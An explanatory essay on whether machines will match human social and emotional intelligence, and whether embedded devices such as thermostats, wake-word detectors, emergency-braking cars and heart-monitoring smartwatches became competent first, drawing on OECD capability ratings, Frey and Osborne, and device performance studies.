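# Will machines match human social and emotional intelligence, and will everyday devices become intelligent first?

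## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Engineers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long pursued two kinds of competence. One is found in ordinary products with computers inside them, such as a thermostat that detects when a house is empty or a hearing aid that picks one voice out of a noisy room. The other is the ability to understand people and deal well with them, which most adults use all day without much thought. A familiar forecast is that everyday devices will become good at their narrow jobs before any machine understands people as well as people do, and that the gap in social and emotional understanding will close later or never.

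Predicting that machines will match human social and emotional intelligence later is different from predicting that they never will, and no date can settle the second prediction. Both depend on what counts as a match. A machine might pick the right answers in a quiz about emotions, but people might still find it tiresome to live with. It might also be good company for years without feeling anything. Some of the disagreement about whether machines have caught up comes from people having different achievements in mind.

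### The terms, on one invented evening

An *embedded system* is a computer built into another product, such as a thermostat, a car or a hearing aid, to do a fixed job. It has *functional intelligence* if it reliably senses, decides and acts well within its job, whether or not it understands anything beyond that job.

The terms for understanding people are easier to define with an example. Ruth comes home from work. Her flatmate and good friend Owen calls from the kitchen to ask how her day went. She says "Fine", goes into her room and shuts the door hard.

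Owen now needs *social intelligence*, the ability to perceive, interpret and respond well to other people in changing situations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines it in nearly the same way and emphasises social cues. Ruth has given him two cues that contradict the only word she spoke.

*Emotional intelligence* is the narrower ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Researchers can measure it by asking people how perceptive they think they are, or by setting them problems and scoring the answers. Only the scored answers are useful for comparing people with machines, because a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT) can easily describe itself as a good listener after learning from text in which countless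 people do the same.

*Theory of mind* means working out what another person believes, wants, knows or feels, and using it to predict what they will do. Suppose Ruth had her performance review this afternoon, and a colleague of hers has told Owen. Ruth has told nobody about it and thinks nobody at home knows. If Owen starts by asking about the review, she will wonder who has been talking about her. He has to choose his first question based on what she believes he knows, which differs from what he does know.

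Empathy comes in two forms. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another person feels and why. Owen has it once he works out that Ruth is humiliated and not just tired. *Affective empathy* is feeling something in response to her feeling, as Owen does if his stomach drops a little when the door bangs. In most people the two go together, but a person can have one without the other. A confidence trickster, for example, relies on cognitive empathy, and affective empathy would hinder him.

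### Three standards for a match

Under the *test standard*, a machine matches people if it scores as well as they do on questions about emotions and social situations. A researcher could write up Ruth's evening as a paragraph, add four options for what Owen should do next, and give the question to a language model and a thousand adults. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they produce numbers. But they fix the right answer in advance, whereas nobody in the flat has an answer key, and the door may just have caught a draught.

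Under the *conduct standard*, a machine matches people if its behavior with real people over time produces comparable results. One result is whether Ruth comes out and talks tonight, and a better one is whether she still confides in Owen next spring. Results are harder to judge than they look because, as the OECD experts warn, people tend to believe that an AI system is socially responsive even when it is not. Ruth's report that a machine had understood her would therefore be some evidence, but much weaker than evidence that her evenings had improved.

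A machine meets the *experience standard* if it has feelings and cares, rather than only behaving as if it did. There is no agreed test for this. The OECD's experts drafted a scale for consciousness along with their scales for other abilities. The OECD published the draft in a technical report but left it out of the official set.

Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another. Someone can answer every question about Ruth correctly and then walk straight into her room. A nurse at the end of a double shift may do everything right while feeling very little. A six-year-old may be very upset for Ruth and still make the evening worse.

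### What each observer would have to do

The thermostat in the hall has to detect that somebody is home and that the flat is at 17 degrees, infer that the heating should come on, and switch it on. Responding to Ruth's mood is not part of that job, so the thermostat hasn't failed if it takes no account of the slammed door. How well it does its job that evening is a test of functional intelligence, not of any of the three standards.

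The voice assistant on the shelf has a job that brings it closer to people. It has to separate speech from street noise, recognise that "Fine" was an answer to Owen and not a command, and infer that nobody has asked it for anything. It should then stay quiet, and it probably will, but only because it does so whenever nobody says its wake word. On a different evening Ruth might have been glad of a question or some music, and the same silence would have been a small failure. This is a minimal version of the conduct standard, and one evening is not enough to judge by because a fixed habit can look like tact.

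Owen could also type the story into a chatbot and ask what is wrong. The language model would have to infer from the short answer and the hard-shut door that Ruth is upset, possibly about something unrelated to Owen, and suggest that he leave her alone for a while before he asks. This is close to an exam question and falls mainly under the test standard. But Owen has already done the perceiving. He decided the door was worth mentioning, and his word "hard" already suggests that Ruth is upset. A multimodal model, meaning a language model that also takes in images, sound or video, would have to pick out the bang from the evening's other noise and judge whether temper or a draught caused it. If it then spoke to Ruth, the conduct standard would apply in full.

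Owen, a good friend, knows that Ruth usually talks about her day for ten minutes, which no microphone could pick up from this evening alone. He notices her silence and connects it with the review. He guesses that she is not angry with him, waits twenty minutes, knocks, and asks if she wants to eat, without mentioning work. He still remembers the next day. He could pass a written test on all this, but the conduct standard measures how he behaves over the following days. It also bothers him to see her unhappy, and the experience standard is about that feeling.

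### Which human is the yardstick?

Owen is better at this than most people. The median adult, whom half of all adults outperform, might knock at once, or might say nothing all evening except to mention the washing-up. Someone in the top quarter would do better. A trained therapist would do better still at some of it, but the two are hard to rank on one scale because a therapist sees Ruth by appointment and never hears the door. A machine could match the median adult and fall well short of the others, so it would be fair to say either that it has caught up with humans or that it is nowhere near.

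How close a machine comes to matching people depends on whether it is compared with the average person or the best one. *SocialEval* (2025) tested language models and people, in Chinese and English, on interpersonal abilities such as cooperation and emotional resilience. On the Chinese version, the average person scored 80.2 overall, the best human score was 85.7, and o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, scored 77.3. On cooperation alone, o1 scored 82.4, almost the same as the average person's 82.7 but still seven points below the best. These models are old, so their scores are little guide to how current ones would do. But the choice of comparison made a large difference, since the best overall human score was 5.5 points above the average, while o1 was only 2.9 points below it.

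A high total score can also hide a weakness in the ability that matters for the case at hand. *NICE* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, tested five leading models and a human reference group on 137 questions based on Chinese social situations. The models had higher overall accuracy than the humans but were consistently weak in communication. The weakness was in conversation over several turns, nonverbal signals and synchrony (roughly, the way people fall into step with one another), which make up nearly all of Ruth's evening.

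The forecast is about what "people" can do, so the median adult is the fairest comparison, and anyone comparing machines with experts or the best scorers should name that group. Under the conduct standard, the comparison also seems to need to account for familiarity. People usually take their troubles to someone who knows them, so a machine that has spent a year with Ruth should be compared with an ordinary person who has also spent a year with her. Under the experience standard, the choice of comparison group hardly matters, because nearly every adult has feelings and there is no median to beat.

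### The OECD's ladder

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, are one of the more explicit scales running from simple machine behaviour to full human ability. There are nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that engineers solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything humans can do in the domain. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the indicators.

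The social interaction scale has seven dimensions. Embodiment (whether the machine has a body), social memory (what it carries over from earlier meetings) and identity (whether it is a distinct individual) describe how demanding the social situation is. The other four are skills: social communication, affective skills, social perception and social problem solving. The table condenses the OECD descriptions, and its last column applies them to Ruth's evening.

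| Level | What the machine can do | With Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detects that someone is present and gives scripted responses; memory and identity never change | Plays its usual greeting |
| 2 | Tells individuals apart, detects emotion from tone and context, recalls some events and adapts slightly | Recognises Ruth, registers that "Fine" sounded tense, and drops the greeting that annoyed her last week |
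| 3 | Reads body language, infers intent, keeps a consistent but developing personality, handles simple group situations | Takes the shut door as a wish to be alone |
| 4 | Grasps motives, the strength of an emotion and its effects on behaviour; copes with ambiguity | Allows for the draught, and judges when to knock |
| 5 | Fits into any social setting, with unlimited adaptive memory and deep emotional understanding | Does what Owen does at his best, and would do as well at a stranger's funeral |

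The OECD's sample tasks are more concrete. Taking turns at a road intersection is level 3, attracting a waiter's attention is level 4, and describing a scene from another person's perspective is level 5. The last rating seems odd, since language models can do that task fairly well in writing.

The experts put both GPT-4o and AIBO at level 2. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had strong social memory and could discuss Ruth's situation at length once somebody had typed it in, but it had no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. AIBO, Sony's robot dog, has a body and could follow Ruth to her door. It also has basic perception and a basic identity, but it is much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives a system a level when it consistently and reliably has *most* of the abilities described there, so two systems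 can share a rating even if they lack different abilities.

The OECD describes full human social interaction, level 5 and the top of its scale, as taking place over time between beings who have bodies, so a chatbot cannot reach that level however well it converses. Some would not require a body, since two people who have only ever written to each other can understand each other very well. If a social match does require a capable body, it cannot arrive before capable robots do, which makes part of the forecast's order of events true by definition.

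The ratings support the forecast less than one might expect. Social interaction, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world) were all at level 2, and vision was at level 3. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that robots were no closer to human ability in handling objects than chatbots were to human social skills.

But a level 2 on one scale is not the same distance from human ability as a level 2 on another, because each scale marks the steps of progress in its own field and they share no common unit. The scales also rest on different kinds of evidence. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications and found half of them at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. For social interaction, they had few benchmarks and relied heavily on judgement about individual systems. The human standard at the top of the scale also varies.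 According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, some scales compare machines with average people and others with experts.

More important for the first half of the forecast, the scales measure how much of a general human ability a machine has, and a device can be functionally intelligent without having such an ability. The OECD lists robotic vacuum cleaners at level 1 of robotic intelligence and postcode readers at level 1 of vision, while noting that vision systems at that level do their single task almost perfectly under tight conditions. A device can therefore be at the lowest level and still be fully competent at its job. Level 5, the top of the robotics scale, requires highly skilled social intelligence, with home help for disabled people as one example, so building the most demanding devices would also require solving the problem of social intelligence.

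All these ratings date from November 2024 and leave out later "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The OECD report that introduced the indicators in June 2025 presented them as a beta version, with a first full version to follow. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* deferred OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 to the next edition and promised an update in early 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* also named updating as a priority for 2026. The OECD's list of AI publications up to 17 November 2026 shows no revised ratings, though the list is incomplete. The level 2 rating for social interaction is therefore a judgement on two-year-old machines and a weak guide to what current ones can do.

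In May 2026 the OECD published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. Routine information processing and administrative work are the most exposed, and jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility are the least. The measure is based on the same nine scales, so it reuses their ratings of machines' social ability and doesn't test them independently.

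## Why were everyday devices expected to become intelligent first?

The idea that everyday devices would become intelligent first owes a good deal to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at PARC, Xerox's research laboratory in California, though the devices he planned barely needed to be intelligent. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) argued that computers should vanish into ordinary objects, as electric motors had. A factory in 1900 ran dozens of machines from a single engine, but by 1991 a typical car had twenty-two motors that its driver never thought about. Computers were already in thermostats, light switches, stereos and ovens. Weiser wanted hundreds of networked computers in every room and expected this to become the main way of using computers over the next twenty years.

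"No revolution in artificial intelligence is needed," he wrote. His prototypes relied mostly on location. Staff wore badges that receivers around the building could identify, so doors opened for the right person and phone calls followed people from room to room. A program with a record of who was in a room and which files were open on the room's display could write a diary entry for a meeting without understanding what anyone said.

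Weiser also described an imaginary morning in the life of a woman called Sal. As she stirs before waking, her alarm clock asks "coffee?", though it can recognise only "yes" and "no". Later she can't remember a woman called Mary from a recent meeting. The computer finds the meeting and lists who attended, but Sal decides to write to Mary. The devices do well in this story because people do all the social work. Weiser was predicting where computers would be, and his essay gives no reason to think that machines would be slow to understand people.

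### Ambient intelligence

The Dutch electronics company Philips was more ambitious. In 1998 it held a series of internal workshops on what consumer electronics might be like in 2020, and these produced *ambient intelligence*, a research programme for surroundings whose hidden devices sense people and adapt to them. The European Commission used the idea to launch a programme of research in information technology with a budget of 3.7 billion euros. Emile Aarts, one of the leaders of the work at Philips, summarised the five properties of such surroundings in a set of slides, *Ambient Intelligence*:

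- *Embedded*: many invisible devices are spread through the surroundings.
- *Context aware*: the devices have information about the situation they are in.
- *Personalised*: they can recognise you and suit your needs.
- *Adaptive*: they change in response to you and your surroundings.
- *Anticipatory*: they act on your wishes before you have consciously expressed them.

Weiser's badges and doors already covered most of this list, but anticipation is much harder. To anticipate what Ruth wants when she comes home, a house has to infer her wishes from her behaviour, which is a form of theory of mind. In *True Visions*, Aarts and Encarnação (2006) defined the "intelligence" in ambient intelligence as "specific forms of social interaction", but conceded that the goal was still out of reach. By their definition, a fully intelligent home would already have some of the social ability that is forecast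 to arrive later.

A narrow technical task can quickly become a social one. *The AMI innovation narrative*, by the sociologists Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, describes a visit to Philips's laboratories, where a shop window tracked a shopper's eyes and displayed the shoes she was looking at. Tracking one person's eyes is a well-defined technical problem, but people often shop in pairs, and the window could not tell whose eyes to follow. Shoppers may also look at things they don't want, or not want passers-by to see what they looked at, and the visitors and researchers discussed what would happen if the window were outside a lingerie shop.

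### Picard's case for emotional skills

In *Affective Computing*, a technical report that preceded her 1997 book of the same name, the MIT computer scientist Rosalind Picard argued that computers would need emotional skills. She thought these skills would make computers better at helping people and might also make them better at making decisions.

Her example of the first benefit was a good teacher. In a passage from the book in Mediamatic's *Affective Computing* (1997), the teacher notices a student's emotional cues and responds to them, perhaps by leaving hints so that the student still feels the discovery was his own. She based her case for the second benefit on research on people. At a lecture marking the book's publication, covered in MIT News's *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential*, she explained that too much emotion wrecks reasoning but too little also does damage.

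The two reasons lead to different forecasts. If emotional skill only helps a machine deal with people, a tutoring program needs it but a thermostat doesn't. If good decisions also depend on something like emotion, even a machine that never deals with people would do its job worse without it, and functional intelligence could not get far ahead of emotional intelligence. The second reason looks weak now. Its evidence came from human brains, and in the year the book appeared, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without anything resembling a feeling.

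### What ten years of research changed

After a decade of ambient intelligence research at Philips, Aarts and his colleague Boris de Ruyter published *New research perspectives on ambient intelligence* (2009). Probably their most revealing finding, they wrote, was that social intelligence and design "play a dominant role in the realization of the vision", alongside computing and cognitive intelligence. As Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon summarise the paper, devices should follow manners and conventions, show that they understand people's emotions and motives, and reason consistently and transparently so that people trust and accept them.

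On a strong reading, this means that devices need social intelligence to be welcome in the home at all. The two halves of the forecast would then be linked, because a household device could not be fully competent until a good part of the social problem was solved. Aarts and de Ruyter's wording is weaker because it concerns only the requirements of their own vision, which included anticipation. Augusto, Bohlen and colleagues, from outside Philips, gave them some support in *The Darmstadt Challenge*. They argued that smart environments needed a more "social-aware" intelligence to act on people's behalf, though they offered this as a thesis rather than a result.

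The smartphone is evidence against the strong reading. In 2001, advisers to the European Commission imagined Maria, a business traveller whose wrist device clears her through immigration and whose hotel room adjusts to her tastes. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon point out that the iPhone soon did more or less what someone like Maria needed, without being proactive or socially intelligent. Enormous numbers of people welcomed it. It mostly acted on instructions, so it rarely had to infer what its owner wanted.

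The 2009 finding can also be read less favourably. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon see a pattern in which the promised intelligence failed to arrive and the programme's leaders then redefined and postponed it. Aarts conceded in a 2009 talk (abstract in AmI Conferences' *Keynotes*) that the original ideas "no longer hold", but he attributed this to a change in what people wanted. The programme's leaders may have turned to social intelligence partly because they had discovered that it mattered and partly because it gave them something new to promise. Even so, the shop window's difficulties were real. A device that acts without being asked has to judge what people want, so for such devices the two halves of the forecast depend on each other.

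### The argument from feedback

The best reason for expecting devices first has to do with how machines improve:

1. A machine gets better when an engineer or a learning algorithm can compare what it did with what it should have done, and correct it.
2. This goes fastest when the job has few possible states, the error is measurable, feedback comes quickly and mistakes are cheap.
3. Many narrow jobs have all four of these features, and dealing with people has almost none of them.
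4. Devices with narrow jobs should therefore become competent first.

Suppose the thermostat in Ruth and Owen's hall has to hold the room at 20 degrees. If the temperature is *T*, the error is 20 − *T*. A simple rule turns the heating on when the error rises above half a degree and off when it falls below minus half a degree. The thermostat has to track only the temperature and whether the heating is on. A sensor that takes a reading every minute supplies 1,440 measurements of the error a day. If the room keeps overshooting because the radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, an engineer can see this in the readings within the hour and change the rule so that the heating goes off sooner. Until then, the mistake only makes the hall slightly stuffy.

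Suppose Owen wants to get better at comforting Ruth. The error would be the difference between how she feels after he tries and how she would have felt if he had responded in the best possible way. Nobody can measure either feeling. The most useful evidence is whether she still confides in him next spring, which he won't know for months. They may also disagree about how well he did, since Owen may think it was considerate to leave her alone for twenty minutes while Ruth thinks he was slow to knock. Only Ruth knows how she feels, and she may well say "Fine" again if he asks.

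He can't replay the evening with a different opening question, either, and there may be only five evenings like it in a year. If he gets one badly wrong, she may stop telling him things, and then he will have even less to learn from.

Engineers can also narrow a task further so that a machine can do it. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gives several examples. Kiva Systems put bar codes on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way, and builders can move work from a muddy site into a factory, where tasks vary less. The nearest social equivalent is probably a script. Frey and Osborne rated cashiers and telemarketers as highly automatable because they deal with people all day but in ways that don't require much social intelligence.

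The thermostat's error is this clear only because somebody chose 20 degrees. If Ruth likes 21 and Owen likes 18, a sensor reading can't settle what the temperature ought to be. An anticipatory thermostat would have to choose the number itself, and it would then face some of Owen's difficulties, because evidence about whether it had chosen well would be late and disputed.

### How Frey and Osborne measured the social bottleneck

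Frey and Osborne wanted to know which of 702 American occupations computers could take over. They identified three kinds of work that would hold automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

With help from other machine-learning researchers, they began by hand-labelling the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought existing computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data.

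Next they described every occupation with nine scores from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what jobs require. Four of the scores stood for social intelligence: negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others, and social perceptiveness (noticing how other people react and understanding why). They then trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the nine scores, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations.

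Frey and Osborne's model put 47 percent of US employment in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. Those occupations averaged 37 for social perceptiveness and 32 for persuasion, compared with 51 and 48 for occupations with a probability below 0.3. Manual dexterity scores were higher in the most automatable occupations, averaging 36, compared with 22 in the least automatable. Frey and Osborne suggested that automation might come in two waves with a slowdown between them. Transport, office and factory work would be automated first, and work that depends on creative and social intelligence would be automated last.

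These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the hand-labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time. But the labels were the researchers' own opinions, so the test shows only that they were consistent in thinking socially demanding jobs hard to automate, not that they were right. The O\*NET scores also measure how much social skill a job requires, not how hard that skill is to build into a machine.

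### Social knowledge as a by-product

Frey and Osborne thought social intelligence was hard to automate because recognising natural emotion in real time was difficult, and responding to it intelligently was harder still. Even in plain text, chat programs had failed to pass as human in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell them apart. Frey and Osborne attributed this largely to the difficulty of giving machines "common sense", which people have but find hard to put into words.

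A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, including novels, advice columns and quarrels between strangers. If the text describes a woman who says "Fine" and shuts her door hard, a model will predict the next sentence better if it has learned something about how people behave when they are upset. Developers were trying to build systems that were good with language in general, and the models also learned a good deal about social behavior without anyone having to spell it out. That is how a general-purpose model like o1 could come close to the average person's score in *SocialEval*.

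The feedback argument relied on the assumptions that engineers would have to build each skill separately and that machines would have to learn social skill from social results. Training a machine to predict text avoids both requirements. The possible states are endless, but a computer can calculate the error for every word immediately, and a wrong guess during training does almost no harm. Frey and Osborne had described much the same method for translation, where Google could judge its software by how closely it reproduced the work of United Nations translators. They did not foresee that ordinary text could supply common sense in a similar way.

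But this kind of training measures only how well a model predicts text. A model can become very good at predicting what people write about comforting a friend without anyone checking whether a friend felt better. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings come quickly, but they record whether somebody liked a reply, not whether it helped months later. By-product learning therefore undermines the expected order mainly under the test standard, because the signal needed under the conduct standard is still late, disputed and partly private.

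### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers could already play draughts well when no robot could see and move about as well as a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over a very long time, and they feel effortless because we are unaware of the work our brains do.

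*Moravec's paradox*, as people now call it, does not clearly support the forecast, because clearing a table and reading a friend's mood both feel effortless. Frey and Osborne noted that homes are cluttered and full of irregular objects, and that robots struggled with small variations in a task and with recovering after they dropped something. In a set of slides, *Future of Employment*, they predicted that automated workers would reach warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes. They still expected machines to overcome these physical difficulties sooner than the social ones, but the OECD's equal ratings for object handling and social interaction did not clearly support that order.

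Clearing a table meets only some of the conditions in the feedback argument. It is easy to see at once whether a plate is in the cupboard or on the floor, but plates, glasses and leftovers can be arranged in countless ways, and breakages cost money. The case for devices becoming intelligent first is therefore strong for a thermostat, which only has to sense the temperature and switch the heating on or off, and much weaker for a household robot. Moravec's paradox gives no reason to expect a robot that can do Ruth and Owen's washing-up before a program that can comfort Ruth.

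## How intelligent have everyday devices become?

The voice assistant on Ruth and Owen's shelf listens all day for its wake word, a job it does without the internet. A machine should be good at this, according to the argument from feedback, because there are only two possible answers and engineers can check each one against a recording. Cars that brake automatically and watches that check the heart have harder jobs, and researchers have measured how well these devices perform.

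### Fitting a model onto a chip

A learned model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts until the model gives the right answers. Training takes far more computing power than a household product has. According to *Embedded Intelligence*, an introduction from the engineers' professional body IEEE, engineers usually train the model beforehand on a cluster of powerful processors, then compress it and convert it to run on the device's own chip. Engineers run the model on the device because some jobs need an answer within milliseconds and the connection may fail. Sending a constant stream of sensor readings to a data centre can also use more power than running the model locally.

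The most common form of compression, *quantization*, stores each weight less precisely. Suppose a model's weights all lie between −1 and 1. At full precision, each weight takes 32 bits, enough for about seven significant figures. Eight bits can represent only 2⁸ = 256 values, so engineers space that many levels evenly across the range, about 0.008 apart, and store the number of the nearest level. A weight of 0.300 becomes 0.302. Four bits allow only 16 levels, about 0.13 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.333.

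To find the memory a model needs in bytes, multiply the number of parameters by the bits for each and divide by eight:

| Model | 32 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word model, 250,000 parameters | 1 megabyte | 0.25 megabytes | 0.125 megabytes |
| Small language model, 3 billion parameters | 12 gigabytes | 3 gigabytes | 1.5 gigabytes |
| Larger language model, 8 billion parameters | 32 gigabytes | 8 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes |

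The first row is close to a real case. *Sub 8-Bit Quantization of Streaming Keyword Spotting Models for Embedded Chipsets* (Zeng, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022) describes a wake-word model of about that size from Amazon's Alexa division. Software cuts the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond slices and reduces each slice to 20 numbers, which record how much energy it has at different pitches. The model takes in about eight-tenths of a second of sound at a time and gives a probability that the wake word is there. The device averages its recent probabilities and wakes up if the average passes a threshold.

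The Amazon team trained the model with the rounding already in place so that the weights could adjust to it. At 8 bits, the model shrank from 912 kilobytes to 228 and needed a little over a quarter as much processing. On about 4,000 hours of audio, the 8-bit model made 3.5 percent more false detections than the original when both missed the same share of real wake words. The 4-bit model made 8.7 percent more.

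Shrinking a model can do more damage than its accuracy score suggests. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (Jakuš and Džapo, 2025) describes a small model that listens for the word "Marvin" on a microcontroller, a cheap one-chip computer of the kind that runs appliances. The model was shrunk from 384 kilobytes to 31, and the chip's built-in accelerator could run it in under 4 milliseconds. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 97.1 percent. Only 195 of the 11,005 test clips contained the word, so a device that never responded would have scored 98.2 percent, higher than the shrunken model.

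Shrinking the model raised false triggers from 64 to 309 on the 10,810 clips without the word, and reduced misses from 31 to 15 on the clips with it. The smaller model responded too readily, and a stricter threshold might have prevented some of the added false triggers.

Language models now fit on good phones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters with 4 bits each, and Apple's own phone model has about 3 billion. Estimates for larger models can be optimistic. According to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needs around 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and is feasible on a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory. That would leave no memory for the phone's other software. In the tests in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language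 Models* (2026), a model of similar size took about 7.5 gigabytes while running, because a running model needs memory for more than its weights.

### Connected devices and devices that run models

The number of connected devices is a poor guide to how many are intelligent. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 13 percent more than a year earlier. Businesses accounted for 45 percent of them. The firm forecasts 39 billion in 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). Many of these devices do very little. An electronic price label on a supermarket shelf, for example, only displays the number that the shop sends. A hearing aid, on the other hand, can run a learned model without ever going online.

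The available figures on devices that run learned models are sales of chips that can run them. ABI Research's *On-Device AI Chipset Shipments by Workload* (2025) forecast shipments of 1.3 billion such chips for phones and PCs in 2025. ABI Research's *TinyML AI Chipset Shipments to Top 4.1 Billion by 2031* forecasts growth of 37 percent a year for very small, low-power chips in everything other than personal and work devices. Working backwards from 4.1 billion in 2031 at that rate gives about 850 million for 2026.

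One year's sales don't show how many devices are in use, and some of these chips may never run a model. But if sales had always grown at 37 percent a year, about 3 billion chips would have been sold by the end of 2026. Since there are more than 21 billion connected devices, this suggests that only a small minority run a learned model of their own.

### Cars that brake for themselves

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and it brakes the car if the driver doesn't. The best evidence on how well this works is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched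 these records to police crash reports from 16 states.

The analysts did not know how far each car had been driven, so they used a second kind of crash, one that the braking system cannot affect, to estimate how much each group of cars was on the road. Suppose cars without the system run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 crashes of the second kind, and cars with it do so 51 times. The system would then have cut rear-end crashes by 49 percent. The analysts also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors. Cars with the system might crash less simply because they are newer, so the analysts corrected for the general safety of newer models.

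The table gives their estimates of how much each system reduced the crashes it is meant to prevent, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| System | All crashes studied | Fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian braking, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
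| Lane-departure warning alone, running off the road | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning plus steering assistance, running off the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | No clear effect |

The reduction in rear-end crashes was 45.5 percent for cars from model years 2015–2017 and rose to 51.6 percent for those from 2021–2023. The effect of a system that is switched on may be larger, because PARTS knew which cars had the equipment but not whether drivers had turned it off.

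The result for pedestrians is much weaker, probably in part because cameras have trouble in the dark. Another reason may be that a car in the same lane is large and moves predictably, while a person at the kerb may or may not be about to step out. A driver who catches a pedestrian's eye, or sees him arguing on the phone, has some idea what he will do next. If such cues matter much, pedestrian braking is partly a social problem, as the Philips shop window was.

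Regulators also think the technology has further to go. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard that covers both vehicles and pedestrians and requires braking systems to activate at speeds of up to 90 miles an hour. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites early tests in which cars from model year 2025 could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency.

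A braking system can also fail by stopping the car for no reason. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers about 295,000 Honda cars. The agency reviewed 475 reports of possible false braking, about one for every 620 cars, three of which involved an alleged crash. Honda suggested that some owners had misunderstood the system. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal.

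These reports can't give a true rate, because most drivers who experience false braking never write to a regulator. They do show why engineers can't simply make the system more cautious. A lower braking threshold would prevent more crashes but cause more false stops, much as a lower wake-word threshold catches more real commands and more stray ones. NHTSA has asked carmakers and the public for data on false braking before it finalizes the rule.

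### Watches that check the heart

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes and often comes and goes without symptoms. A smartwatch checks for it by shining light into the wrist and timing the pulse. The version tested in the Apple Heart Study analysed one minute of pulse every two hours, switched to every 15 minutes after an irregular reading, and gave an alert once five out of six readings were irregular.

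*What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this study and two similar ones, on Huawei and Fitbit devices. The three studies had over a million participants, most of them fairly young, and between 0.23 and 1 percent received an alert. In the Apple study, researchers offered everyone who received an alert a stick-on patch that records the heart's electrical signal (an ECG) for a week. About a fifth sent one back, and about a third of those patches showed atrial fibrillation.

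The two alerts in three that the patch didn't confirm weren't necessarily false, because people put the patch on after the alert, when their rhythm might have returned to normal. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* reports that the patch confirmed 84 percent of the alerts that came while somebody was wearing it.

Missed episodes are harder to count. Requiring five irregular readings out of six limits false alarms but misses short episodes. In the Fitbit study, only 67.6 percent of the people whose patches recorded atrial fibrillation got an alert at the time. Comparisons with implanted monitors, which record continuously, are more encouraging. *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* found that watch algorithms detected up to 82 percent of recurrences in patients already treated for the condition. The patients they missed typically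 had the irregular rhythm less than 0.01 percent of the time.

A randomised trial gives the clearest sign that watches find cases doctors would otherwise miss. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) studied people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke at two Dutch medical centres. Epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026) reports that, among the 437 participants, six months of monitoring with a watch found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6 percent, compared with 2.3 percent under usual care. That is roughly 21 people against 5. The difference was partly due to staff who reviewed the heart recordings remotely within 24 hours.

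Detecting more cases of atrial fibrillation with wearables may not prevent strokes. As of late 2025, Johnson and colleagues knew of no prospective evidence that treating people whose atrial fibrillation was found by a wearable made them better off. They also worried about the burden on everyone else. The world has about 560 million smartwatch users. If each user who got an alert then wore a patch for a week, clinics would have 31 million days of recordings to analyse.

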